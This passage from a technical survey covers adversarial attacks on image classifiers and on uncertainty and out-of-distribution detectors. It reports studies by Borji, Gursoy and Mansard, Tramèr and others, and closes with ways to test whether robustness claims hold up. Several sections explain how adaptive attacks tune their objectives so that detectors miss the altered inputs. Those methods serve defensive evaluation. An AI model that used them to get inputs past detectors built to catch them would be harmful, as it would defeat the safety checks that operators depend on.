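Other studies have found that attacks raise uncertainty, which would make them easier to catch. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues trained a network to distinguish landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. They ran the network 100 times on each image with dropout and measured uncertainty as the variance of the outputs. For one picture of a grenade, the variance was 0.222. PGD made the network classify it as a landmine, and the variance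 rose to 2.454 at ε = 0.02 and 5.614 at ε = 0.03.

PGD's objective was only to change the label, not to keep the variance low. In Carlini and Wagner's dropout experiment, the detector caught nearly all the oblivious attacks on CIFAR-10, but an attack with a better objective almost always evaded it. Detection also depends on the strength of the attack. Kopetzki and colleagues found that two of their evidential models detected a simple one-step attack better than they detected PGD. A weak attack often stops near the class boundary, where uncertainty is naturally high.

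The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the grenade's values, such as 5.614, must come from outputs on another scale, probably the logits. This network applies dropout only just before the final layer, so larger logits tend to vary more between runs even if every run chooses the same wrong class. Part of the increase in variance may therefore come from PGD making the logits larger, rather than from uncertainty about the label.

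Even with this measure, a useful threshold could be hard to find. A one-step attack made the network classify the same grenade as a projectile, with variances of 0.278 to 0.555, depending on the budget. A noisy training image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also flag that image. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the method may not catch every type of attack.

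### Training for robust uncertainty

Kopetzki and colleagues question whether uncertainty should rise on an adversarial example. They argue that since a person still recognizes the frog in an altered picture of a frog, an ideal network would also give the right answer and remain confident. Several newer training methods follow this idea and try to keep the whole prediction, including its confidence, as stable as possible under attack.

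Lu and colleagues treat CLIP's outputs as evidence counts and retrain its image encoder so that the counts for an attacked image match those for the original. This reduced the drop in entropy. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.51% to 30.58%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 64.45% to 54.17%. On satellite images, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 2.26%.

Better accuracy under attack doesn't necessarily bring better uncertainty estimates. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six existing forms of adversarial training with their own method, EV-AT. They measured the share of all inputs that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over every level of coverage. This is close to a joint evasion rate averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, which averages results with and without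 AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, one newer method was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but let slightly more errors through (8.00% against 7.85%).

EV-AT trains an evidential model against an attacker who distorts the evidence counts as much as possible. It works with their logarithms because, if no log αₖ changes by more than ρ, no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. Training encourages small changes but can't ensure them on new images. Compared with the existing method that had the best trade-off, EV-AT raised average accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84% and cut the share of accepted errors from 7.68% to 6.52%.

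Sournac and colleagues conclude that under attack, the existing methods' uncertainty estimates no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a milder conclusion. One of the networks was right on about 52% of attacked images. At that accuracy, a random ranking would give an accepted-error share of 23.8% and a perfect ranking 11.3%. The network scored 13.0%, much closer to perfect. Its remaining ranking mistakes still matter, because to keep its error rate at 5%, it could answer only 26% of attacked images, compared with 55% under a perfect ranking.

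This comparison uses AutoAttack and PGD, which are designed to change labels, not to make the resulting errors look certain. EV-AT's gains are therefore mainly evidence about attackers who ignore the uncertainty estimate. All seven methods might do considerably worse against an attacker who also lowers the entropy of the wrong answers.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, included attacks on uncertainty. They trained Bayesian networks on a random mixture of attacks and tested them on handwritten digits with an L2 budget of 2. Accuracy under PGD was 70%, compared with 6% for an undefended network, and accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at 97%. Another test mixed digits with pictures of clothing. The attacker tried to cause misclassification and high uncertainty on the digits and low uncertainty on the clothing, and the system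 discarded the most uncertain half of the images. At every attack strength, the networks trained on the mixture of attacks did better than a defence that tries to undo the attack on incoming images.

The attacks on digits in these tests raised entropy, which makes errors easier to flag. The undefended network had 53% accuracy under an attack that used 25 steps to change the label and 25 to raise the entropy, and 6% when all 50 steps were used to change the label. Raising the entropy probably pulled images back toward the class boundary and undid some of the wrong labels. An attack designed to cause unflagged errors would change the label and then lower the entropy.

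## Results for out-of-distribution detectors

Researchers test OOD detectors in two ways and often confuse them. In a classifier attack, the tester alters a familiar image until the network mislabels it, then checks whether the detector flags the result. In a detector attack, the tester alters an image to change the detector's score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran both on OSAD, a system trained to resist attacks. Its developers had tested it only with classifier attacks. OSAD's AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones was 81.3% under the classifier attack but 54.4% under the detector attack, not much better than guessing.

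Researchers also disagree about what the detector should do with an attacked picture of a cat. Lorenz and colleagues want it flagged because the network now gets it wrong, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues want it accepted as familiar because it still shows a cat. A detector whose score never reacted to small changes would do very well by Azizmalayeri's standard and be useless by Lorenz's. A safety analysis should use the rate at which wrong answers get through unflagged, which AUROC measures only indirectly in either kind of test.

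### Classifier attacks

Lorenz and colleagues ran classifier attacks against the 16 detectors mentioned earlier. In their largest test, on ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, PGD with a budget of 4/255 made the network mislabel 99.97% of the images. Twelve of the detectors then had an AUROC of 5.2% or less. The table gives the AUROC for five of the 16 under four attacks.

| Detector | PGD | PGD on a small patch | One-step attack | DeepFool |
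|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.74% | 48.40% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

The patch attack changes only a 60 × 60 pixel square but can change those pixels by any amount. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the centre of the whole training set from the distance to the nearest class.

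An AUROC near zero is much worse than guessing. The energy detector scored the attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one in only about 1 of every 800 pairs. At any useful threshold, it would flag ordinary images and let the attacked ones through.

The AUROC also limits how many attacks a detector can catch. Let R be the share of bad inputs it catches at a false alarm rate α. The curve behind the AUROC never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so the area under it is at least R × (1 − α), which gives

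R ≤ AUROC / (1 − α)

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the energy detector could therefore catch at most 0.13% of the PGD images, while flagging images at random would catch 5% of them.

PGD has this effect because it keeps raising the wrong class's logit after the label has changed. Suppose an ordinary image has logits of 5, 2 and 1, which give an energy of about −5.07. If the attack raises a wrong class's logit to 20, the energy falls to about −20. The detector flags high energy, so it rates the image as more normal than almost anything in the training data. The one-step attack and DeepFool change the logits much less, and the same detector scores 74% and 64% against them.

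Reversing the detector to flag unusually low energy would catch nearly all of these PGD images, but it would lower the AUROC against DeepFool from 64% to 36% and would no longer flag unfamiliar images with high energy. Flagging both extremes would avoid that problem, but an attacker could then stop changing the image while its energy was still in the ordinary range.

The Mahalanobis detector detected PGD almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool. The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why. With a budget of 9 instead of 4, PGD would move the point from (−3, 0) to (6, 0), 3 beyond the mean of class B. The classifier is extremely confident there, but the point lies outside the accepted disc, so a Mahalanobis detector flags it. An attack that makes the smallest change it can stops between the two classes. If the accepted regions overlap there, as they did in the example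 at a 1% false alarm rate, the detector accepts the point. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so overlap is likely.

The 99.95% result is therefore mainly evidence about attacks that overshoot. It did not carry over to a smaller network, even against PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 84.5% and missed 48% of the attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate.

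### A combined detector

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, repeated this kind of test with ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. They compared 15 existing detectors with their own, which combines three scores from the same network:

- an energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit
- a fragility score, which estimates how small a change in the features would bring the decision to a tie
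- a consistency score, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the system flips or crops the image

TriScore puts the three signals on a common scale and gives the most weight to whichever is most unusual for the input. The idea is that an attack may keep one signal looking normal but will have trouble doing so for all three.

Averaged over the ten attacks, TriScore had the highest AUROC on every network, between 62.1% and 72.0%. None of these attacks was designed to evade TriScore, yet it gave very little protection at a false alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 13.2% of the attacked images on ResNet50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.4% on ViT-B/16 and 6.8% on Swin-T. On the last two networks, which are vision transformers, it flagged attacked images only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

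The paper also reports FPR@95, which differs from the FPR95 described earlier. Gursoy and Mansard define it as the share of ordinary inputs the detector must flag to catch 95% of the bad ones. For TriScore, that share is between 71% and 89%, depending on the network.

Good results on unattacked data did not predict good results under attack. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal values, was the best of the 16 detectors on ResNet50 with natural unfamiliar images, reaching an AUROC of 88.9%, but it averaged 56.4% under the ten attacks. Three detectors that rely on the geometry of the features lost 26 to 28 points on average across the four networks.

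The energy detector on ResNet50 under PGD at 4/255 is one of the few cases both papers test, and their results are very different. Lorenz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12%, while Gursoy and Mansard report 49.37%. Neither paper explains the gap. The number of attack steps probably doesn't fully explain it, since a 100-step version of the attack in the TriScore paper still gave 43.71%. Other settings, such as the step size, may matter because they affect how far the attack overshoots, and a real attacker would choose the settings that suit them best. An assessor therefore can't compare two detectors using results from separate papers, even when the network, attack and budget have the same names.

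### Attacks on unfamiliar inputs

An attacker can also start from an input that belongs to no known class and try to get the system to accept it. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) studied this case. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.53 on unaltered unfamiliar images and 0.99 on familiar ones, so a confidence threshold could separate many of them. With unaltered images, the attacker also couldn't control which class the network chose. After PGD pushed the same kind of image toward a chosen class, the average confidence was 1.00.

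A detector based on confidence flags inputs with low confidence, so an attack that produces a very confident answer also evades the detector, without a separate term in its objective. Sehwag and colleagues tested two such detectors. ODIN divides the logits by a constant and slightly adjusts the input before computing the softmax probabilities, which separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than plain softmax does. The other method trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for synthetic images from near the edge of the training data.

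These detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar inputs but missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones, the worst case across several combinations of network and data. In the paper's summary of the CIFAR-10 results, attacks starting from photographs collected from the internet reached the attacker's chosen class 81.6% of the time against ODIN and 47.1% of the time against the retrained network. The retraining seems to have helped, although the successful attacks still had an average confidence of 0.99.

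Training a classifier on attacked images didn't solve this problem. Attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made it predict the attacker's chosen class 22.9% of the time when they started from familiar images. Attacks that started from random noise succeeded 87.9% of the time, under the same kind of limit on how much the input could change. The training had made the network stable around familiar images but hadn't covered inputs far from them.

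The limit on how much an attacker may change an input is also harder to justify for unfamiliar inputs. Random noise has no meaning to preserve, so an attacker who can submit arbitrary files has no reason to stay within the limit. It makes more sense when the starting image must stay recognizable. Sehwag and colleagues give the example of custom signs and logos placed near a road, which a traffic sign classifier misclassifies as real traffic signs. They averaged over random lighting, angles and sizes so that the altered signs would still fool the classifier when captured by a camera. They also attacked a commercial content moderation service using only query access and made it classify harmless images as objectionable with high confidence.

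### Detectors trained to resist attack

By 2022, several groups had trained OOD detectors to withstand attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that these groups' evaluations had been too easy. OSAD had been tested with attacks on its classifier, and ALOE had been tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection scores directly, at a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Each figure is an average over eight unfamiliar datasets, except possibly ATOM's, which comes from a separate comparison.

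| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenGAN | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OSAD, softmax | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
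| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |

The first three methods had no special protection against attack, while the last four were protected, mostly through adversarial training. OSAD and HAT attacked only familiar images during training, and ALOE also attacked unfamiliar ones. ATOM aims to resist only attacks on unfamiliar images.

The two vision transformers were nearly perfect without an attack but ranked almost every pair in the wrong order when both kinds of image were attacked. The protected methods mostly held up better, though they did worse on unaltered data. Every earlier method in the comparison still fell below 50% in the last column, including the most robust one, HAT with the OpenMax score, at 41.5%. The robust detector that the paper proposes did better.

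The last column is also the harshest test, because the attacker alters both sets of images, making familiar ones look strange and unfamiliar ones look normal. In effect, the attacker gets the budget twice. Someone who only wants an unfamiliar object accepted doesn't need to alter the familiar images, so the relevant column for that goal is the one where only the unfamiliar images are attacked. HAT with OpenMax kept an AUROC of 64.8% there. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, ATOM kept 72.8%, but it fell to 8.9% when only the familiar images were attacked.

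Some detectors therefore do better than chance against some attackers, but they still miss many attacked images. By the inequality above, a detector with an AUROC of 64.8% can catch at most 68% of attacked unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate. For an AUROC of 72.8%, the limit is 77%. The actual shares could be far lower. The attack on most of the earlier methods was also fairly weak, with ten steps and a single random starting point, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

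In the OSAD comparison, the detector attack left the network's accuracy at 77.7%, while the classifier attack reduced it to 41.9%. Each attack mainly damaged the part it targeted. These results still don't show how often an attacker could make the network misclassify an image without the detector flagging it.

### The Mahalanobis detector under an adaptive attack

The Mahalanobis detector performed best against ordinary PGD, but a 2026 experiment suggests that little of that performance would remain if the attacker took the detector into account. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used an attack that makes a large, visible change to an image while keeping the network's original label. The images become coloured noise, but the network still classifies them with high confidence as, for example, a frog. On CIFAR-10, the attack used an L2 change of about 12, roughly seven times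 the L2 change from altering every value by 8/255. In a pilot with five people, participants recognised 9% of images with changes of about this size.

A good OOD detector ought to flag such images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax and energy detectors flagged none of them, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective:

minimise L(x′) + λ · d(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ 12

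Here L is the classification loss for the original label and d is the distance to the class means. The constraint sets a minimum distance from the original image instead of a maximum, so the new image has to stay far from it.

| λ | Network keeps its label | Mahalanobis detector flags | Softmax detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
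| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

A tiny weight on the distance reduced detection from 100% to 0% without weakening the attack. The same happened with a second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data that the attacker had not used. The attacker therefore needs to know the type of detector but not its parameters. However, the attacker had the network, and both detectors used its features. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, these images transferred poorly between networks. At ImageNet scale, a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of them. Keeping the network secret might therefore help more against this attack than it usually does.

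Borji also tested versions of the detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each class or a different layer of the network. An attack on two layers at once evaded all of them. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged none of the images, even before the attack was adapted. The evasion also worked on a network with adversarial training. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images when the attacker ignored it, so the initial 100% detection rate also depended on the network.

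Borji found that one detector's apparent resistance to the attack came from a badly set threshold. Following the developers' approach, the threshold was calibrated on the same images used to fit the detector, which made those images look unusually typical. On fresh data, the detector's false alarm rate was 77% instead of the intended 5%.

This attack is in some ways easier than the main concern in most safety analyses, because it doesn't have to change the label or hide the change from people. It is most relevant to systems that process inputs without human review. Its success doesn't prove that an attacker could always make a small change that both causes a wrong label and evades this detector. But the distance is a smooth function of the input, so either kind of attack can reduce it by following its gradient. The detector's success against attackers who ignore it is no reason to expect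 it to resist attackers who target it.

### Joint evasion and the weight on the detector

Gursoy and Mansard measured the joint evasion rate directly. They attacked TriScore with full knowledge on 2,000 ImageNet images per network, using 40 steps of PGD at 4/255. At each step, the attack combined the gradient that makes the classifier wrong with λ times the gradient that lowers TriScore's score. They first scaled both gradients to length 1 so that λ alone set their relative weight. The attack treated one part of the fragility score as a constant when computing gradients because that part is hard to differentiate.

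The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector failed to flag at a 5% false alarm rate. The last column is calculated from the number of images each network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | λ = 0 (classifier attack) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | *Misclassified with no attack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | *24.4%* |
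| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | *14.7%* |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | *20.0%* |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | *19.0%* |

On Swin-T, joint evasion rose from 16.3% with a classifier attack to 99.3% at the best λ, then fell to 21.6% at λ = 4. A tester who tried only λ = 4 could use an adaptive attack with full knowledge and still wrongly conclude that the detector stopped almost four in five attacks.

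The last column shows that even this would be misleading, because at λ = 4 the joint evasion rate on every network is close to the share of images that network misclassified before the attack. The attack was probably creating hardly any new errors and mostly hiding existing ones from the detector. This makes sense given the scaling, because if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the detector's gradient would outweigh the other at every step for any λ above 1, and the image would never cross the class boundary. Real gradients are not exactly opposed, but the sharp drop between λ = 1 and λ = 2 is consistent with this explanation.

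No single λ was best for all four networks, and the useful range was completely different from that in Borji's experiment, where 0.001 was enough and 1 ruined the attack. Borji did not scale the gradients, so the λ values in the two experiments are not comparable. A tester has to search for λ separately for each detector and network. The best values in the table may also understate what an attacker could do, since the attack ran once per image with no restarts. ViT-B/16 misclassified almost every attacked image at the best λ, so nearly all the attack's remaining failures were images that TriScore still flagged. A longer attack might have evaded TriScore on some of them.

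The low joint evasion rate for a classifier attack on Swin-T doesn't show that TriScore reliably catches attackers who ignore it, because TriScore flagged only 6.8% of images on the same network in the broader test with ten attacks. When an attack ignores the detector, its joint evasion rate depends heavily on the scores its images happen to get.

### Evasion shared across detectors

Gursoy and Mansard then tested the images built against TriScore on five other detectors, which used top softmax probability, largest logit, energy, a form of entropy, and a score based on the size of a gradient inside the network. At a 5% false alarm rate, at least 99% of the images passed each detector, although the attack had not been optimised against any of them. At least 95% of the images must therefore have passed all five.

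The likely reason is that the five scores depend on the same few quantities. Four are computed from the logits alone, and the fifth also depends on the network's output. An image with one large logit and the rest far below gets a normal score on all five. The separate network and inner-layer detectors that He and colleagues combined in 2017 had much less in common, and about half of the images built against one still passed the other.

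TriScore's three parts are more varied, and they failed on somewhat different images against attackers who ignored them. Each part flagged between 2% and 9% of attacked images that the other two missed. This variety gave little protection against attacks on the combined score, because a single search could lower the whole score. Multiplying the miss rates of several detectors is therefore not valid in a safety analysis, even if tests with ordinary attacks show that the detectors catch different inputs.

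None of the five detectors in the TriScore experiment measures distance in the feature space, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same images would have evaded a Mahalanobis detector. Borji's results suggest that adding one would not have made the attack much harder. At λ = 0.001, Borji's altered images evaded the Mahalanobis and softmax detectors at the same time, even though one uses the features and the other uses the class probabilities.

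## Checking whether a claim of robustness is believable

A low joint evasion rate can result from a good detector or a bad attack, and the rate alone doesn't show which. An assessor who didn't run the test can check a claim of robustness in two ways. The first is to use a theorem that converts the reported numbers into a claim about classifiers, then compare that claim with the best existing classifiers. The second is to test whether the attack works as it should. A successful attack needs neither check, because the evading inputs are evidence that it worked.

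### From a detector to a classifier

A classifier without a detector resists attack on an input only if it gives the right label to every altered version within the budget. A detector can flag the altered versions without knowing the right label. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage amounts to only a factor of two in the budget, if computing time doesn't matter.

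Call a network and its detector together "the system". The system is robust on an ordinary input x at distance ε if

- it labels x correctly and doesn't flag it
- it flags or correctly labels every other input within ε of x

Suppose that the system is robust in this sense on 80% of ordinary inputs. The theorem states that someone could use it to build a classifier that never flags anything and resists every change up to ε/2 on at least 80% of inputs. Given a possibly altered input x′, the new classifier works as follows:

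1. Run the system on x′. If it doesn't flag x′, output its label.
2. If it flags x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system doesn't flag. Call this input z and output the system's label for z. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, take an x on which the system is robust and an altered version x′ within ε/2 of it. If the system doesn't flag x′, its label is right, because x′ is well within ε of x. If it does flag x′, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is unflagged and within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different z, but the triangle inequality limits how far z can be from x:

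d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust at distance ε, so it correctly labels any unflagged input within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore right in every case.

Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who rejects everything else will notice up to two flipped bits, because two flips can't turn one valid message into the other. A receiver who instead chooses the nearest valid message can correct a single flip, so 010 becomes 000. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

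Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector flags an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. The drawback is that it also flags every ordinary input on which the classifier is not robust.

### Comparing a claim with known classifiers

The theorem turns a joint evasion rate into a statement about classifiers. The system can fail on an input by flagging the unaltered version, which happens at the false alarm rate α, or by leaving a wrong answer unflagged within the budget, which happens at the joint evasion rate J(ε, α). The implied classifier therefore has

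accuracy under attack at ε/2 ≥ 1 − α − J(ε, α)

Suppose a report on a CIFAR-10 detector gives a joint evasion rate of 10% at a false alarm rate of 5%, for L∞ changes up to 16/255. If that figure holds for all attacks, a classifier with at least 85% accuracy under attack at 8/255 must be possible. The best result at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, is 73.71%. The developers would in effect be claiming, probably without realizing it, that a classifier can beat that result by more than 11 points.

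Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. Few of their papers reported a joint rate, so he often added up the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the network's ordinary error rate. This can count an input twice, so the papers' actual claims may be stronger than his figures. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one he knew of. The table gives the eight claims for CIFAR-10.

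| Detector | Norm | ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram et al., 2021 | L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller et al., 2019 | L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Feinman et al., 2017 | L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yin et al., 2020 | L2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Li et al., 2019 | L∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | L∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
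| Roth et al., 2019 | L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | L∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |

Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The detector in the first row is more instructive because its developers had used an adaptive attack. The network misclassified 5% of ordinary images, and the detector flagged 20% of ordinary images and missed 19% of attacked ones. The claimed accuracy at an L2 distance of 4 is therefore at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2 exists. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at that distance. He concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector.

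The same paper reported at least 74% accuracy with detection on handwritten digits for L2 changes up to 8.9, which no detector could achieve because the nearest image of a different digit is usually closer than that. An attacker could replace a 4 with an ordinary 9, and a detector that flagged the 9 would be flagging ordinary inputs. Comparing the allowed change with the distance between classes is therefore a quick first test of any robustness claim.

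Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, but several of the claims still look implausible. The Mahalanobis detector's original results imply 81% accuracy at 10/255, and those of Li et al. imply 80% at 13/255. Accuracy under attack can't rise as the budget grows, so both classifiers would also beat the 73.71% record at 8/255. The record holder trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, so the comparison favors the detectors. Ma and Liu's results imply 96% at 2/255, but no network on the leaderboard reaches 96% even on unaltered images. For L2 changes, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 84.86% at a distance of about 0.5, while the results of Yin et al. imply 90% at the larger distance of 0.85.

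The other three L2 claims are harder to update. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, gives 0.5 as the leaderboard's only L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so no newer entry can replace the 10% figure at a distance of 2. A classifier trained for L2 changes of that size might well beat 10%, because researchers have mostly trained classifiers to resist small changes. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) found that existing methods did poorly when trained for L∞ changes of 16/255, and proposed a method for budgets that large. The gap between 10% and 56% is still a good reason to ask for a stronger attack before believing the claim.

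### Limits of the comparison

A claim that implies a record-breaking classifier is suspicious, but the theorem doesn't prove the claim false. The implied classifier has to search every input within ε/2, which is infeasible for a real network, and classifiers that slow might be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and the theorem's construction adds only computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, but the robustness doesn't fully carry over to new images.

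Newer theory gives some reason for caution about this argument. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their result concerns generative tasks rather than classification, so it doesn't show that any of the detectors in the table are robust.

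A claim can also pass the comparison and still be wrong. The results of Roth et al. implied a classifier less robust than existing ones, so the comparison gave no reason to doubt them, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector in 2020.

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch attack's size does not. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in one corner of a 32 × 32 image, then another in the opposite corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but the smallest square patch that covers both is the whole image, or 1,024 pixels. The comparison therefore can't be used to check claims of robustness to stickers and printed patterns.

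The theorem also covers only altered versions of familiar inputs, which have a correct label. A claim that a detector still flags unknown objects after an attacker has altered them implies nothing about classifiers, so there is no record to compare it with. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that cause false flags either, because it counts a flag on an altered input as a success for the defender. A paper that reports only an AUROC doesn't provide the error rates needed for the calculation.

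### Signs of a weak attack

If the theorem doesn't cover a claim, or the claim passes the comparison, the assessor has to examine the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists tests that exposed, or would have exposed, mistakes in earlier evaluations. The table adapts the most useful ones to detectors and adds a test for the weight λ.

| Test | What a sound attack should do |
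|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the change | Evade the system on every input |
| Run an oblivious attack as well | Evade wherever the oblivious attack does |
| Double the number of steps | Succeed about as often as before |
| Try a wide range of λ | Do best somewhere inside the range, not at its edge |
| Raise the budget in stages | Never succeed less often |
| Run attacks that don't use gradients | Rarely fail where they succeed |
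| Fix the random choices of a randomised detector | Succeed more easily |

The first test works because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the input with an ordinary one from another class, which the detector will almost always accept. If the attack still fails, the problem is its search. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the search with λ = 2 stalled before the class boundary, and a larger budget would not have helped.

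An adaptive attacker can always ignore the detector, so an adaptive attack should never do worse than an oblivious one. The tester should compare them input by input, because the two attacks can have equal average success even when only the oblivious one succeeds on many inputs. This comparison would have shown that the attack on TriScore with λ = 4 was too weak on three of the four networks. It would have missed the same problem on Swin-T, where the attack still slightly outdid the oblivious one, so the tester also needs to sweep over λ. A useful sweep runs from weights so small that the detector flags most of the misclassified inputs to weights so large that the attack no longer changes most labels.

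It is easy to check whether an attack used too few steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, full-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-examined an ensemble whose developers had used ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell from 48% with ten steps to zero with 100.

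Pintor and colleagues automated several of these checks. Their software reports a problem when, for instance,

- the gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it
- the loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the input
- the best loss is still improving by 1% or more over the last ten steps
- the attack passes through a successful input but returns a later, unsuccessful one

The last fault affected the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries at the time. It could especially weaken an attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, because the final step may undo one of the two.

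They tried the software on two detectors, using 100 images for each. The first detector adds an extra class for attacks and had kept 75% accuracy in its developers' test. The software showed that the attack was still improving on all 100 images when it stopped, and that it failed on all ten images tried with an unlimited budget. The search sometimes got stuck in the extra class. Using more steps and a loss that avoided this class cut accuracy to 3%. On the second detector, the attack failed on eight of ten images with an unlimited budget, and a corrected attack cut accuracy from 77% to 1%.

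These warnings don't prove that a defence is weak. Unlimited attacks also failed on two to five of ten images for each of five well-known robust classifiers. RobustBench lists no result more than 0.1 points below the AutoAttack score for any of those classifiers, so the warnings haven't been followed by serious breaks. A sixth network looked more doubtful, because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images and the limited one left the network's accuracy at 90%, far above the leaderboard's record.

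Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every test on it, and point out that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

The tests above check for signs of a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct test, which modifies the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then checks whether the attack finds it.

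The test keeps all of the network except its last layer. For each test image x, the tester

1. draws random points well inside the budget around x and gives them, and x itself, the label 0
2. draws one or more random points at exactly distance ε and gives them the label 1
3. trains a new last layer to separate the two groups, and skips the image if it can't do so perfectly
4. runs the original attack on the new two-class network, starting from x

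Each point with label 1 is now within the budget and has a different label from x, so a sound attack should succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of at least 95%.

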